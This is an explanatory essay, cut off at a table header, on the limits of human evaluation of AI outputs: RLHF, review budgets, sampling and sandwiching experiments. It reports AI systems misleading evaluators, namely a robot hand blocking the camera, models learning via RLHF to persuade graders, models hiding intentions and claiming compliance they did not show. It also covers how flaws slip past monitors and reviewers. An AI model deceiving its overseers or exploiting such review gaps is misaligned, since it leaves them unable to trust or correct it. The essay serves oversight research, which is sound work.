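# When Human Evaluation of AI Outputs Stops Working, and Whether Safety Plans Should Say So in Advance

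## How does human judgement train and check AI systems, and what counts as its failure?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge whether something an AI system produced is good, correct or safe. Developers rely on these judgements during training, to steer the system towards some kinds of output and away from others, and afterwards, to decide whether the finished system is fit for use. Both uses rest on the assumption that people can tell, often enough, whether an output is good. That assumption is reasonable for a summary of a short article, but much less so for a proof of several hundred pages or a week's worth of changes to a company's software. Many researchers expect it to fail as AI systems take on work that people cannot assess.

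That expectation bears on the published safety plans in which AI developers set out the dangers they foresee and the measures they will take. If human judgement is going to stop working on some tasks, should a plan state in advance which tasks, and at what level of AI capability? An answer has to start with how developers use human judgement now.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbots are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. After this first stage of training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, gives the example of a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. A raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with text about senators,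 executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers call everything after the first stage post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part that uses people's preferences.

The method predates chatbots and was used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games without giving them a scoring rule. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method was attractive because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or program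 one. RLHF still depends on people being able to recognise good outputs that they could not produce themselves.

With language models the procedure has three steps. First, developers train the raw model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds in the right form. Second, people compare its responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. They choose its settings so that the numbers predict the labellers' choices:

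P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 88% if it is 2 higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scored 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored 2 lower. The model learns to predict what people prefer by adjusting its scores to reduce this penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

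In the third step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as the expected value of the learned reward plus a regularising term, which typically penalises the language model for moving too far from its initial version. The reward model replaces direct human judgement in this step, scoring responses that no person has read.

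If a share q of labellers prefers A to B, the formula fits that pair best when r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)), which is about 0.41 when 60% prefer A. The calculation does not use the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict known independently of the labellers, so r measures the labellers' approval, and it measures quality only as far as their approval does. The third step then applies what engineers call optimisation pressure, which means that training selects outputs that win approval, for whatever reason they win it. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy and treats over-optimisation of it as a standing hazard of the method.

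### AI feedback, rubrics and checkable rewards

In 2022 the comparisons came mostly from paid labellers. AI models now do much of that work, and cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a capable AI model costs less than a cent.

AI feedback follows the RLHF procedure, except that a model compares the responses instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also picks which of two responses better fits a given principle. These choices then train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. Anthropic says it uses its current constitution at several stages of training, and its Claude models use the document to generate training conversations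 and rank possible responses. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) dates the document's release to 21 January 2026.

Rubrics break a judgement into smaller ones. For a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, one rubric in Lambert's book first requires that the response include exactly five, which anybody can check by counting. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to feedback on student essays. An AI judge marks each rubric item separately, and the weighted marks together determine the reward. The paper justifies this approach by arguing that a plain preference between two pieces of feedback is highly subjective and encourages the model to exploit the rater's tastes.

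Some tasks don't need a judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in 2024 for their work on Tülu 3, where this stage used about 10,000 prompts, compared with roughly a million preference pairs in the previous stage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then made the method central to training its R1 model, which learned to reason largely through checkable problems. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of training compute. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, with extensive reinforcement learning in each field, and then merging their skills into one model (nine specialists in the case of Kimi K3). *RubricHub* (2026) notes that checkable rewards require a task with a clear ground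 truth. DeepSeek ended R1's training with a mixed stage, in which reward models based on preferences handled general requests.

### The judgements that remain

People are still involved in all of these methods, but further from the individual output. Somebody decides that a set of software tests is a fair measure of good code, though a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole that the test writer never considered. Somebody writes the principles, or approves a rubric that a model drafted. Somebody also decides to trust the AI judge, usually after comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample, and the judge's own training generally included human preferences. Lambert cites work showing that such judges are inconsistent and rate their own responses above those of other models.

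People also still rate outputs directly. Lambert reports that companies across the industry still regard human data as a substantial competitive advantage, and he expects that AI feedback will never fully replace it. Companies' own documents offer a little weak evidence of this. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training texts, but doesn't separate people's preferences from a model's. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on the model and its testing, has a section on crowd workers. Lambert also describes an arrangement in which developers send most comparisons to an AI judge and the challenging ones to people. This makes good economic sense, but it gives people the items on which their judgement is likely to be least reliable.

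People also check AI systems outside training. Staff read samples of outputs to see whether the automatic scores make sense. Auditors, inside or outside the company, look for behaviour that training should have removed; Casper and colleagues proposed that companies disclose details of their RLHF process to make such audits possible. Before a release, someone has to weigh the test results and decide whether to go ahead. That decision can rest on hundreds of automatic measurements and still be a human judgement, because the measurements do not determine which risks are acceptable or whether the tests covered the right ones.

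These remaining judgements matter more for safety than their number suggests. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gives the example of judging whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Letting the agent act and seeing who gets hurt would settle the question, but he does not want to run that test. A person, or a system that people have reason to trust, has to read the record of those actions and judge.

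### What counts as failure

Human evaluation fails when approval, the verdict people give, no longer tracks quality well enough for the evaluation's purpose. Quality is how good, correct or safe an output actually is, whether or not anyone can tell. Approval tracks quality when the outputs people approve tend to be the better ones.

The last four words of the definition matter because human evaluation can fail for one purpose while it still serves another. A reviewer who catches nine serious flaws out of ten is an excellent source of training signal, since flawed outputs lose reward nine times in ten and the model moves away from them. But if she is the final check on an agent that will carry out 10,000 jobs, and one job in a hundred contains a serious flaw, she stops 90 flaws and passes 10. If each flaw is a badly formatted invoice, passing 10 does little harm. If each is a leaked password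 database, the check has failed, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. Human evaluation can therefore fail long before people are reduced to guessing.

Whether human evaluation fails depends on the task, the evaluator, the model's capability and the review budget, meaning the evaluator's time, money and tools. The failure point is the combination of these at which approval stops tracking quality well enough. Optimisation pressure can bring that point closer because training favours whatever a labeller overrates. She may judge ordinary responses well yet misjudge the ones that training selects. Training can even make a model better at convincing her without making it better at the task.

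### Random and systematic error

All judges make mistakes. What matters most for the failure of human evaluation is whether they make the same ones.

Suppose 101 people judge whether an answer is correct. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them is right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes largely cancel out (this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785). Now suppose something about the answer, such as a confident tone or an error in a step that looks routine, misleads everyone in the same direction. If each person is now right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

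| Number of judges | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A developer can average out random errors in human judgement by collecting more labels, and with enough evaluators the group's verdict becomes nearly infallible. More labels don't remove systematic errors, because the evaluators share them, and adding evaluators then makes the group almost certain to be wrong.

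Real batches contain both kinds of output. If the shared misperception affects one output in five, a single judge is right 56% of the time and the majority of 101 judges is right about 79% of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise that figure above 80%. It is hard to detect the misperception from the votes, because roughly 60 of the 101 judges agree with one another in both columns of the table. Someone has to know the ground truth to tell which column an answer belongs to.

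RLHF carries labellers' errors into the reward model. If 60% of labellers prefer one response, the fitted reward favours it by 0.41, whether or not it is the better one, and extra labels only make that figure more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, which effectively caps the model's confidence in any predicted choice at 95%. This accounts for contractors whose attention wanders, but not for contractors who all see the same thing and make the same mistake.

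Casper and colleagues describe such a case. Developers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional simulation, but the annotators judged it from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of moving towards the object, which looked the same on screen. More annotators watching the same images would have made the same mistake. A second camera angle would have exposed the problem, so Casper and colleagues class this kind of missing information as tractable. A gap in knowledge or understanding that all the annotators share is harder to fix.

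Lambert writes, as a rule of thumb, that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. This seems to suggest that human raters share few errors. If so, their mistakes should mostly average out across many raters, whereas asking one AI judge the same question 101 times does not provide 101 independent judgements. But Lambert's rule describes preference data as companies collect it today, much of it on requests that ordinary raters understand. Casper and colleagues expect that human feedback on advanced systems will typically be biased in unknown ways. They note that annotators' mistakes can already be correlated, for instance when instructions to avoid harmful text lead them to favour evasive answers. Both claims can be true, because a rater who has little bias when judging a recipe may have a great deal when judging a cryptographic protocol.

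### The prediction of failure

The worry was at first that careful evaluation takes too much time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug. The paper calls the problem of supervising well with limited human time scalable oversight. In this version of the problem, people can judge the result soundly but can't do so often, and the paper's main proposal is to combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones.

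Later writers made the stronger claim that people would be unable to judge some outputs reliably with any reasonable amount of effort. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) accordingly redefined scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. They had in mind models that have important knowledge their supervisors lack, and models that intentionally mislead their supervisors.

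OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) forecast that current techniques such as RLHF would not scale to AI systems much smarter than people, because the techniques rely on human supervision and people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably. It announced a new research team, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date, to solve the problem of controlling such systems within four years. A footnote added that other assumptions could also break down, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. The forecast was candid but very general, since "much smarter than us" doesn't specify a task or a level of ability that anyone could measure.

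Casper and colleagues made the prediction more precise in the same month. They divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They classed careless mistakes by tired annotators as tractable. The fundamental problems included that people can be misled and that they cannot evaluate difficult tasks even with perfect information and extended time. As evidence, they cited cases in which people had missed errors in summaries written by existing AI systems and security weaknesses in code written with AI assistance. They acknowledged that the line between the two groups is not sharp. Their claim also leaves open whether people with better tools or AI assistance could do what unaided raters cannot.

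A year later, Leike reported experiments in which his team at OpenAI had trained large models on labels produced by much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The large models did noticeably better than their teachers on a range of ordinary language tasks, but barely better at predicting preferences, which is the task RLHF needs. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that this was reasoning by analogy, because people differ from small models. He also said that raters could, at that time, usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good, and argued that evaluating work is in general easier than producing it. If he is right, people should still be able to judge AI systems' work on many tasks after those systems surpass them at doing it. That ability may not last indefinitely, since Leike expected a time when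 there would be no better expert to hire, at any price, to check the labels.

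## Is there one capability level at which human evaluation fails?

Human evaluation may not fail at a single capability level, because reviewers can also run out of time, perhaps long before they meet an AI system that they could never understand. There is still a serious argument for a single level above which people can't check AI systems' work, and the idea is natural if there will one day be no better expert to hire. If it were right, a safety plan would only have to state where that level lies.

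### Losing access to the ground truth

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic explains why there might be one capability level at which human evaluation fails. If a person can read a transcript (the record of what a model wrote and did) and see whether anything went wrong, she has access to the ground truth. She can correct the model's training, then read new transcripts to check whether the correction worked. If the model is smarter than she is, its behaviour may be too complex for her to follow and its flaws too subtle for her to notice. In that case, she can't judge the transcript or tell whether any of her corrections are working.

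OpenAI's 2023 forecast about systems much smarter than people relies on the same reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the team that OpenAI announced with that forecast, illustrated this reasoning in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared people supervising such systems to first graders trying to supervise people with several doctorates. More time would not help, because a first grader who spent a year examining a topology thesis would still be unable to tell whether its proofs hold.

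The comparison assumes a gap of that size on every task. Hubinger did not think people had reached that point, and wrote that they could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. Leike prefers to describe the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks, which he considers roughly equivalent to supervising an agent smarter than its overseers. The hard-tasks wording is more useful for a safety plan because a developer can list tasks, but there is no agreed scale for being smarter.

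### The budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that discussions of overseeing very intelligent AI systems usually miss the more central case, in which the systems take a great many actions. A person would understand any one action after investigating it for long enough, but nobody has time to spend that long on each.

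Shlegeris starts from the number of actions a developer has to oversee. When there are many, the developer can spend only a tiny fraction of the project's total budget on human review of each one, and that amount determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can detect. Shlegeris also expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models, which would already change the world on a large scale without being much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape detection if the developer spent its whole budget on examining it, but very plausible that it would escape the review it would actually receive.

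In an example from the discussion below his post, someone tells an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes code, runs some tests and submits the change. A reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it adds a security hole. She needs to understand the relevant part of the software, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, but she doesn't need to know the best possible fix. A competent engineer can do this, though it might take her an afternoon.

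Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between lacking the resources to check an action and being unable to check it at all stops mattering for arbitrarily subtle actions, if checking just one would take more resources than the entire project. His disagreement with the threshold view is therefore about which failure developers will meet first and which accounts for most of the danger. He has the better case on the first point, because a developer can run out of reviewing hours just by running more copies of the model it already has.

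Shlegeris's argument is weakest where it assumes that reviewers would understand an output if they had enough time, which Casper and colleagues deny for some difficult tasks. An experiment could help settle this for a given task. Experimenters would plant flaws in outputs and give reviewers ten minutes, an hour or a whole day to find them. If the share of flaws found kept rising with time, the developer could catch more by paying for more reviewing hours. If it levelled off below the share the developer needs, more hours would not help. Shlegeris would like research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it, particularly when people search code for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

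### A week of reviewing

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 10,000 outputs a week, and its reviewers have 500 hours to judge them, or three minutes per output. If a sound judgement takes 40 minutes, the reviewers can soundly judge only 750 outputs, or 7.5%. Judging all of them soundly would take nearly 6,700 hours a week, which would require about 167 full-time reviewers. The company has the equivalent of 12 or 13.

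Forty minutes is a reasonable figure. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took experienced professionals seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupations then compared the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour. At that rate, the company's reviewers would get through fewer than 500 outputs a week.

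The company could tell its reviewers to spend three minutes on each output, and its records would then show that people had reviewed everything. Something close to this happened at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got into the product. By April 2026, the total had roughly tripled, but the pool of reviewers had grown by only half.

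| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra load by clicking "approve". The study did not find that quality suffered. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, though this measure misses flaws that nobody has noticed yet. The results therefore show that reviewers paid less attention to each change as volume grew, but they do not show that bad code got through.

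Other writers also expect the volume of AI output to strain human review in other areas. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, predicts that human review of AI-written code will become a formality performed under time pressure, and recommends that independent AI agents do the reviewing instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect, as Shlegeris does, that volume will threaten human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand.

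### What a sample can catch

With 500 hours, human evaluation fails as a full check of the 10,000 outputs, but the company can still evaluate a sample. If it picks 750 outputs at random and has each reviewed for the full 40 minutes, it can learn a good deal about the rest. The figures below assume that a reviewer recognises every flaw in an output when given 40 minutes.

| Flawed outputs among 10,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Average number outside the sample |
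|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 54% | 9 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92 or 93 |
| 1,000 | practically certain | 925 |

Checking a sample is a good way to find common faults. If one output in a hundred contains a security hole, the company will almost certainly find out within the week, and can correct the model or stop using it. By then, though, more than 90 of the 100 holes will already be in the software. A sample can also miss rarer faults entirely. If 38 outputs in the batch were flawed, the sample would still include none of them about one week in twenty, so a clean sample doesn't show that the batch is free of catastrophic outputs.

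Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic for their proposed audits, in which independent auditors would question AI developers' staff to see whether they understand the work AI did for them. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. They therefore recommend that, when failure rates are low, auditors choose projects that show signs of trouble.

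The company in the example could do the same. Suppose an automatic monitor picks the 750 most suspicious outputs, including 60 of the 100 flawed ones. The reviewers now catch 60 flaws instead of seven or eight, for the same 500 hours. The gain depends on the monitor, though, and the reviewers will never see a flawed output that it doesn't pick. The company also can't estimate the overall rate of flaws from outputs selected for being suspicious, which is why Bodkin and colleagues would keep some of the selection random.

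So far the difficulty has been throughput, the number of sound judgements that reviewers can make with a given budget. Shlegeris distinguishes this from latency, the delay before a judgement arrives. Hiring another 155 reviewers would solve the company's throughput problem, but each judgement would still take 40 minutes. An agent that needed approval for 30 risky actions, one after another, would spend 20 hours waiting, and the company would be under strong pressure to let the agent proceed without approval. Delay also harms training in which a model keeps learning from judgements of its latest outputs, because the model has changed by the time a judgement arrives.

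### When checking is easier than producing

Leike's hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves depends on work being easier to check than to produce. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of tasks where this is true and tasks where it isn't. Solving a Sudoku can mean trying many candidates for each square, while checking a finished one only means confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit. Checking is easy here because the rules are few and explicit, and everything the checker needs is on the page.

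Diets, by contrast, are easier to propose than to evaluate. Anybody can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but as Wei notes, it would take years to establish whether the diet benefits the general population. Claims that something has no flaws are also hard to check. A reviewer can usually confirm a reported security hole quickly, but to confirm that there are none, she has to consider every way in.

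A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether people can check its work. People can easily check a program that solves any Sudoku in a fraction of a second, but even a mediocre chatbot can propose diets faster than anyone could test them. Wei also expects AI to become much better at tasks with quick, reliable checks than at others, because training works best on them. If he is right, models will tend to overtake people first on tasks whose results people can still check. If a safety plan named a single capability level for all tasks, that level would be too low for Sudoku and too high for diets.

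Human checkers may not keep up with AI even when checking takes far less time than a person would need to do the work. In *GDPval*, judging the work took perhaps a seventh of the time that a professional needed to produce it. At that ratio, a manager can check a colleague's day of work in about an hour, but she would fall behind an AI system that does the same task in minutes. Martin Monperrus, who writes about software research, has a rule never to pair "an infinite producer with a finite checker". He makes this point about scientific papers. AI can now generate one in minutes, but a reviewer still needs hours to check it.

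### What else moves the failure point

The failure point also depends on who is judging and what tools they have. An engineer who knows a piece of software may need 40 minutes for a change that would take a newcomer two days, and someone who can't program might never manage it. Tools can shorten the work for all of them. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a thorough set of tests does much the same for code. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests first, but can then reuse them for every later answer to the same problem. AI reviewers can also catch some of what people miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

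How a developer trains a model can move the failure point even when the task and the judges stay the same. Leike describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge a model's solutions to school maths problems. When his team trained the model only to reach correct answers, people became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the team also trained it to write correct solutions that a small checking model would rate as correct, people became faster and more accurate. The problems were easy, and the time limit was meant to make judging hard, so the result may not carry over to harder work. Still, it means a developer can't assume that last year's reviewing time will be enough for this year's model, even on the same tasks.

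The point at which human evaluation fails also depends on which property the reviewer is judging. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can check what appears on the screen, but not whether the site is leaking private messages. People may be able to judge whether an output is correct long after they can no longer judge whether it is safe, because safety also covers what happens in conditions they haven't seen. To judge honesty, the reviewer needs evidence about what the model knew and what it was trying to do, since a false statement can be an innocent mistake and a true one can be part of a deception. Hubinger notes that the misaligned models found so far were easy to detect, partly because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. He expects later models to hide their intentions better, and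 a reviewer could then lose the ability to judge honesty on tasks where she can still tell whether the answers are correct.

The purpose of the verdict also matters, because training doesn't need one for every output. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions on a fixed budget. Accurate labels cost a notional $1 each, and unreliable ones, produced by a much smaller model, cost 10 cents. With $65, the best policy was to buy only cheap labels, which gave 70% accuracy. With $257, it was to make about 90% of the labels cheap, which gave 77%. With $4,097, it was to buy only accurate labels, which gave 87%. They also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. Shlegeris had raised this possibility, which matters because a developer that needs fewer labels can spend more human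 time on each. If so, the 750 sound judgements a week might be plenty for training. But the experiment used ordinary questions with known answers, and the models had probably learned much of the material already.

A release decision is harder, partly because of optimisation pressure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns of this pressure in research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers who found nine in ten planted flaws before training might find far fewer of the flaws that remain afterwards, which are the ones that matter for a release.

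### What an advance statement would have to specify

If people can reliably evaluate some aspects of many tasks but not others, a sentence such as "human oversight will become unreliable at superhuman capability" doesn't specify where evaluation fails. A useful statement would name the class of task, the property being judged, and the reviewers' expertise, tools and time per output. It would also give the number of outputs, the share that gets a sound judgement, the longest acceptable delay, the purpose of the verdict and the rate of missed flaws acceptable for that purpose. It would still include a capability level, the one at which the developer expects one of these figures to stop holding.

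The company in the example might write such a statement about changes that agents make to its own security software. It could state that engineers who know the software find nine in ten planted flaws when they have a test suite and 40 minutes per change, and that they can review 750 changes a week this way. It could also state that when there are more changes than that, it will not count human review as a barrier against rare flaws.

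The company could write part of this today, because the limit of 750 changes a week holds for any model whose changes take 40 minutes each to check. The effect of a better model is harder to state. If its changes took four hours each to judge, the same reviewers could cover only 125 a week, and if no amount of time were enough, they could cover none. To find out which to expect, the company needs to measure how well its reviewers judge outputs whose flaws somebody already knows.

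## How well do people judge AI outputs when the right answer is known?

Researchers measure how well people judge AI outputs by showing them outputs already known to be right or wrong and counting their mistakes. The error rate is the share of all outputs that a person misjudges. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts as right. A developer deciding whether to release a system should worry more about false positives, which let bad work through, than about rejections of good work, which waste money.

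The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their figures are a poor guide to how often people misjudge a model today. The findings about people are much less dated, and the kinds of mistakes people made still matter.

### What people miss on their own

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company to answer four-option multiple-choice questions. Five people answered questions from school, university and professional exams. The other five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, the participants got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. Published estimates for experts are 90% on the exams and about 94% on the stories without a time limit. The story questions require only good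 English and careful reading, so the time limit held those participants back. Extra time would have helped less on the exam questions, where participants often lacked the knowledge.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested how well people review code written by ChatGPT, which is closer to real evaluation work than answering questions is. The researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in the code and record what each one was, so the researchers knew which bugs reviewers should find. Other contractors, from the same pool that rated outputs for ChatGPT's training, then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python programming experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals.

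AI models caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote short reviews with few comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular software library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They added that some people could surely outperform the models. The result therefore measures the workforce that was supplying OpenAI's training signal in 2024. A safety plan that relies on human review needs that kind of figure more than an estimate of what the best engineer could find.

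Judges sometimes lack the evidence they need. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read text from 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the system had followed instructions about how to work, had followed them partly, or had only claimed to. Their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. The study was tiny and its designers deliberately made the task hard, so the zero shouldn't be taken as a typical rate. But a reader who sees only the system's description of its work has little evidence to judge it by. More time with the same text would probably not help much, though a log of what the system did might.

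### What AI assistance changes

Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could do better with help from a model they had reason to distrust. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the result only at the end. This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any person, except that someone can check their work.

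The experiment simplified this design. Participants could talk to the model, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), but couldn't retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
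| Vote of four people using the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, partly because they questioned it closely. Some asked about each of the four options separately and restarted the conversation in between, so an earlier answer couldn't influence the next. On the stories, participants asked for a quotation that supported the answer and then looked for it in the text, which takes much less time than reading the whole story.

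The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. Each figure for people comes from only four participants. The researchers removed one person from each group who had scored far above the rest when working alone (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback.

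The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. With the model's help, their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. The group's vote had 99% confidence, the maximum the researchers allowed, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those 84. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them confidently and plausibly.

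Voting also helped less on the exam questions once people had the model. Combining four people's answers raised accuracy by about nine percentage points without the model but by under three with it, as we would expect if the model had led several people into the same new errors. On the stories, voting helped more with the model, raising accuracy by nine points rather than one, perhaps because people could check quotations against the text. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast suggests that it is useful to ask whether people judging with AI assistance can check the assistant's claims or have to trust them.

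McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers the first kind of help by training a model, CriticGPT, to point out specific problems in code, which reviewers could then check themselves. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone. They also reported more nonexistent bugs than those working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT did by itself, because they often deleted its weaker comments.

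The team then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that far for only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was no answer key here either, so the critiques could have persuaded reviewers to see faults that weren't there. Even so, ChatGPT's training data probably rewarded some errors that two human raters in a row would have missed.

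Later researchers have found it harder to help human judges than these results might suggest. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked long answers by GPT-4 and could search the internet. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give meaningful help to judges who know that an AI system is usually but not always right. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) takes sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions. Non-experts describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI system builds it, with the aim of getting as close as possible to what an expert supervisor would achieve. This task is much closer to how people currently use AI, but it has no convenient answer key because reviewing a large body of code takes substantial expertise.

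### When training selects for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected people's ability to judge a model's outputs. They had people evaluate outputs from before and after RLHF and compared the verdicts with the ground truth. Bowman and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues used models that had already been through RLHF, but did not measure this effect.

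The first task used the same collection of stories that Bowman and colleagues used, but with two possible answers to each question instead of four. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the full passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

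The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, a general model of what chatbot users prefer and one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these stories. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

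| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
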